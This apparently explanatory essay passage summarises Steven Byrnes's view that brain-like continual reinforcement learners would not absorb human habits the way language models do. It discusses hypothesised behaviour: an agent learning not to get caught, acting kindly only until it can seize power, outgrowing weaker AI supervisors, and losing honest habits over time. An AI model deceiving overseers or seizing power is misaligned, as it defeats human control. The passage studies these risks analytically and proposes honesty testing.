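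Defenders of open-endedness add that the same methods can make other systems safer, for example by generating varied attacks on a model before its release. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but reply that the risks still need study.

### Would a brain-like learner be more dangerous?

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, thinks how a machine acquires its abilities matters even more than whether it is open-ended. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he expects a future type of AI that uses the human brain's learning methods, which nobody yet fully understands. It would be a reinforcement learner with a world model and would keep changing as it worked. Of the programmes in the table, OaK is probably the closest to this.

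Byrnes argues that language models get most of their competence by imitating people. In a partly invented example, an untrained model has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a particular difficult proof. Training on text raises the chance to 0.1%, and later reinforcement learning raises it to 30%. The chance doubles about 164 times in total, and about 156 of those doublings, or 95%, come from training on text. Models pick up human habits along with the competence, and the kindness people show in the text is usually genuine.

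A brain-like learner would not copy people automatically. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would not want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Byrnes says it would, by default, treat people like any other complicated part of its surroundings. Its desires would come from a reward written by programmers, and rewarding good behaviour can also teach an agent not to get caught behaving badly. Byrnes expects that, without new techniques, such a system would act kindly only until it had a chance to seize power.

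Continual learning would also make supervision harder. Some researchers hope that a weaker, trusted AI could supervise a stronger one by checking a small sample of its decisions. Byrnes replies that if the stronger AI has spent six months building a company, each decision depends on what it learned in that time. The supervisor would have to learn much of the same material to judge even one decision, and its own goals might shift while learning it.

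Byrnes is less pessimistic in one respect, because programmers would write a brain-like learner's reward themselves, whereas evolution chose human drives only indirectly. That would leave one fewer step at which the goals could go wrong. This makes Clune's AI-generating algorithms look riskier than OaK, because a search might produce both the learning rule and the agent's drives. Byrnes also takes human kindness as evidence that a suitable reward could exist, though he says nobody knows how to write it.

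Byrnes's argument depends on a machine that does not exist. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, he guesses that language models will level off before they reach AGI, though he admits they have not levelled off yet. In his 2026 review, published on 4 December, he keeps the same basic view and still describes the brain's learning method as more powerful than language models. The year's mathematical proofs make that view harder to assume, but they do not address his point about where a machine's motives come from.

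The two kinds of risk may combine. Byrnes warns that reinforcement learning for competence could weaken the good habits that language models pick up from text. If developers add continual learning too, an agent could start with those habits and gradually lose them. Researchers could test for this by running such an agent for months, giving it the same honesty tests every week, and comparing its results with those of a copy that has continual learning switched off.
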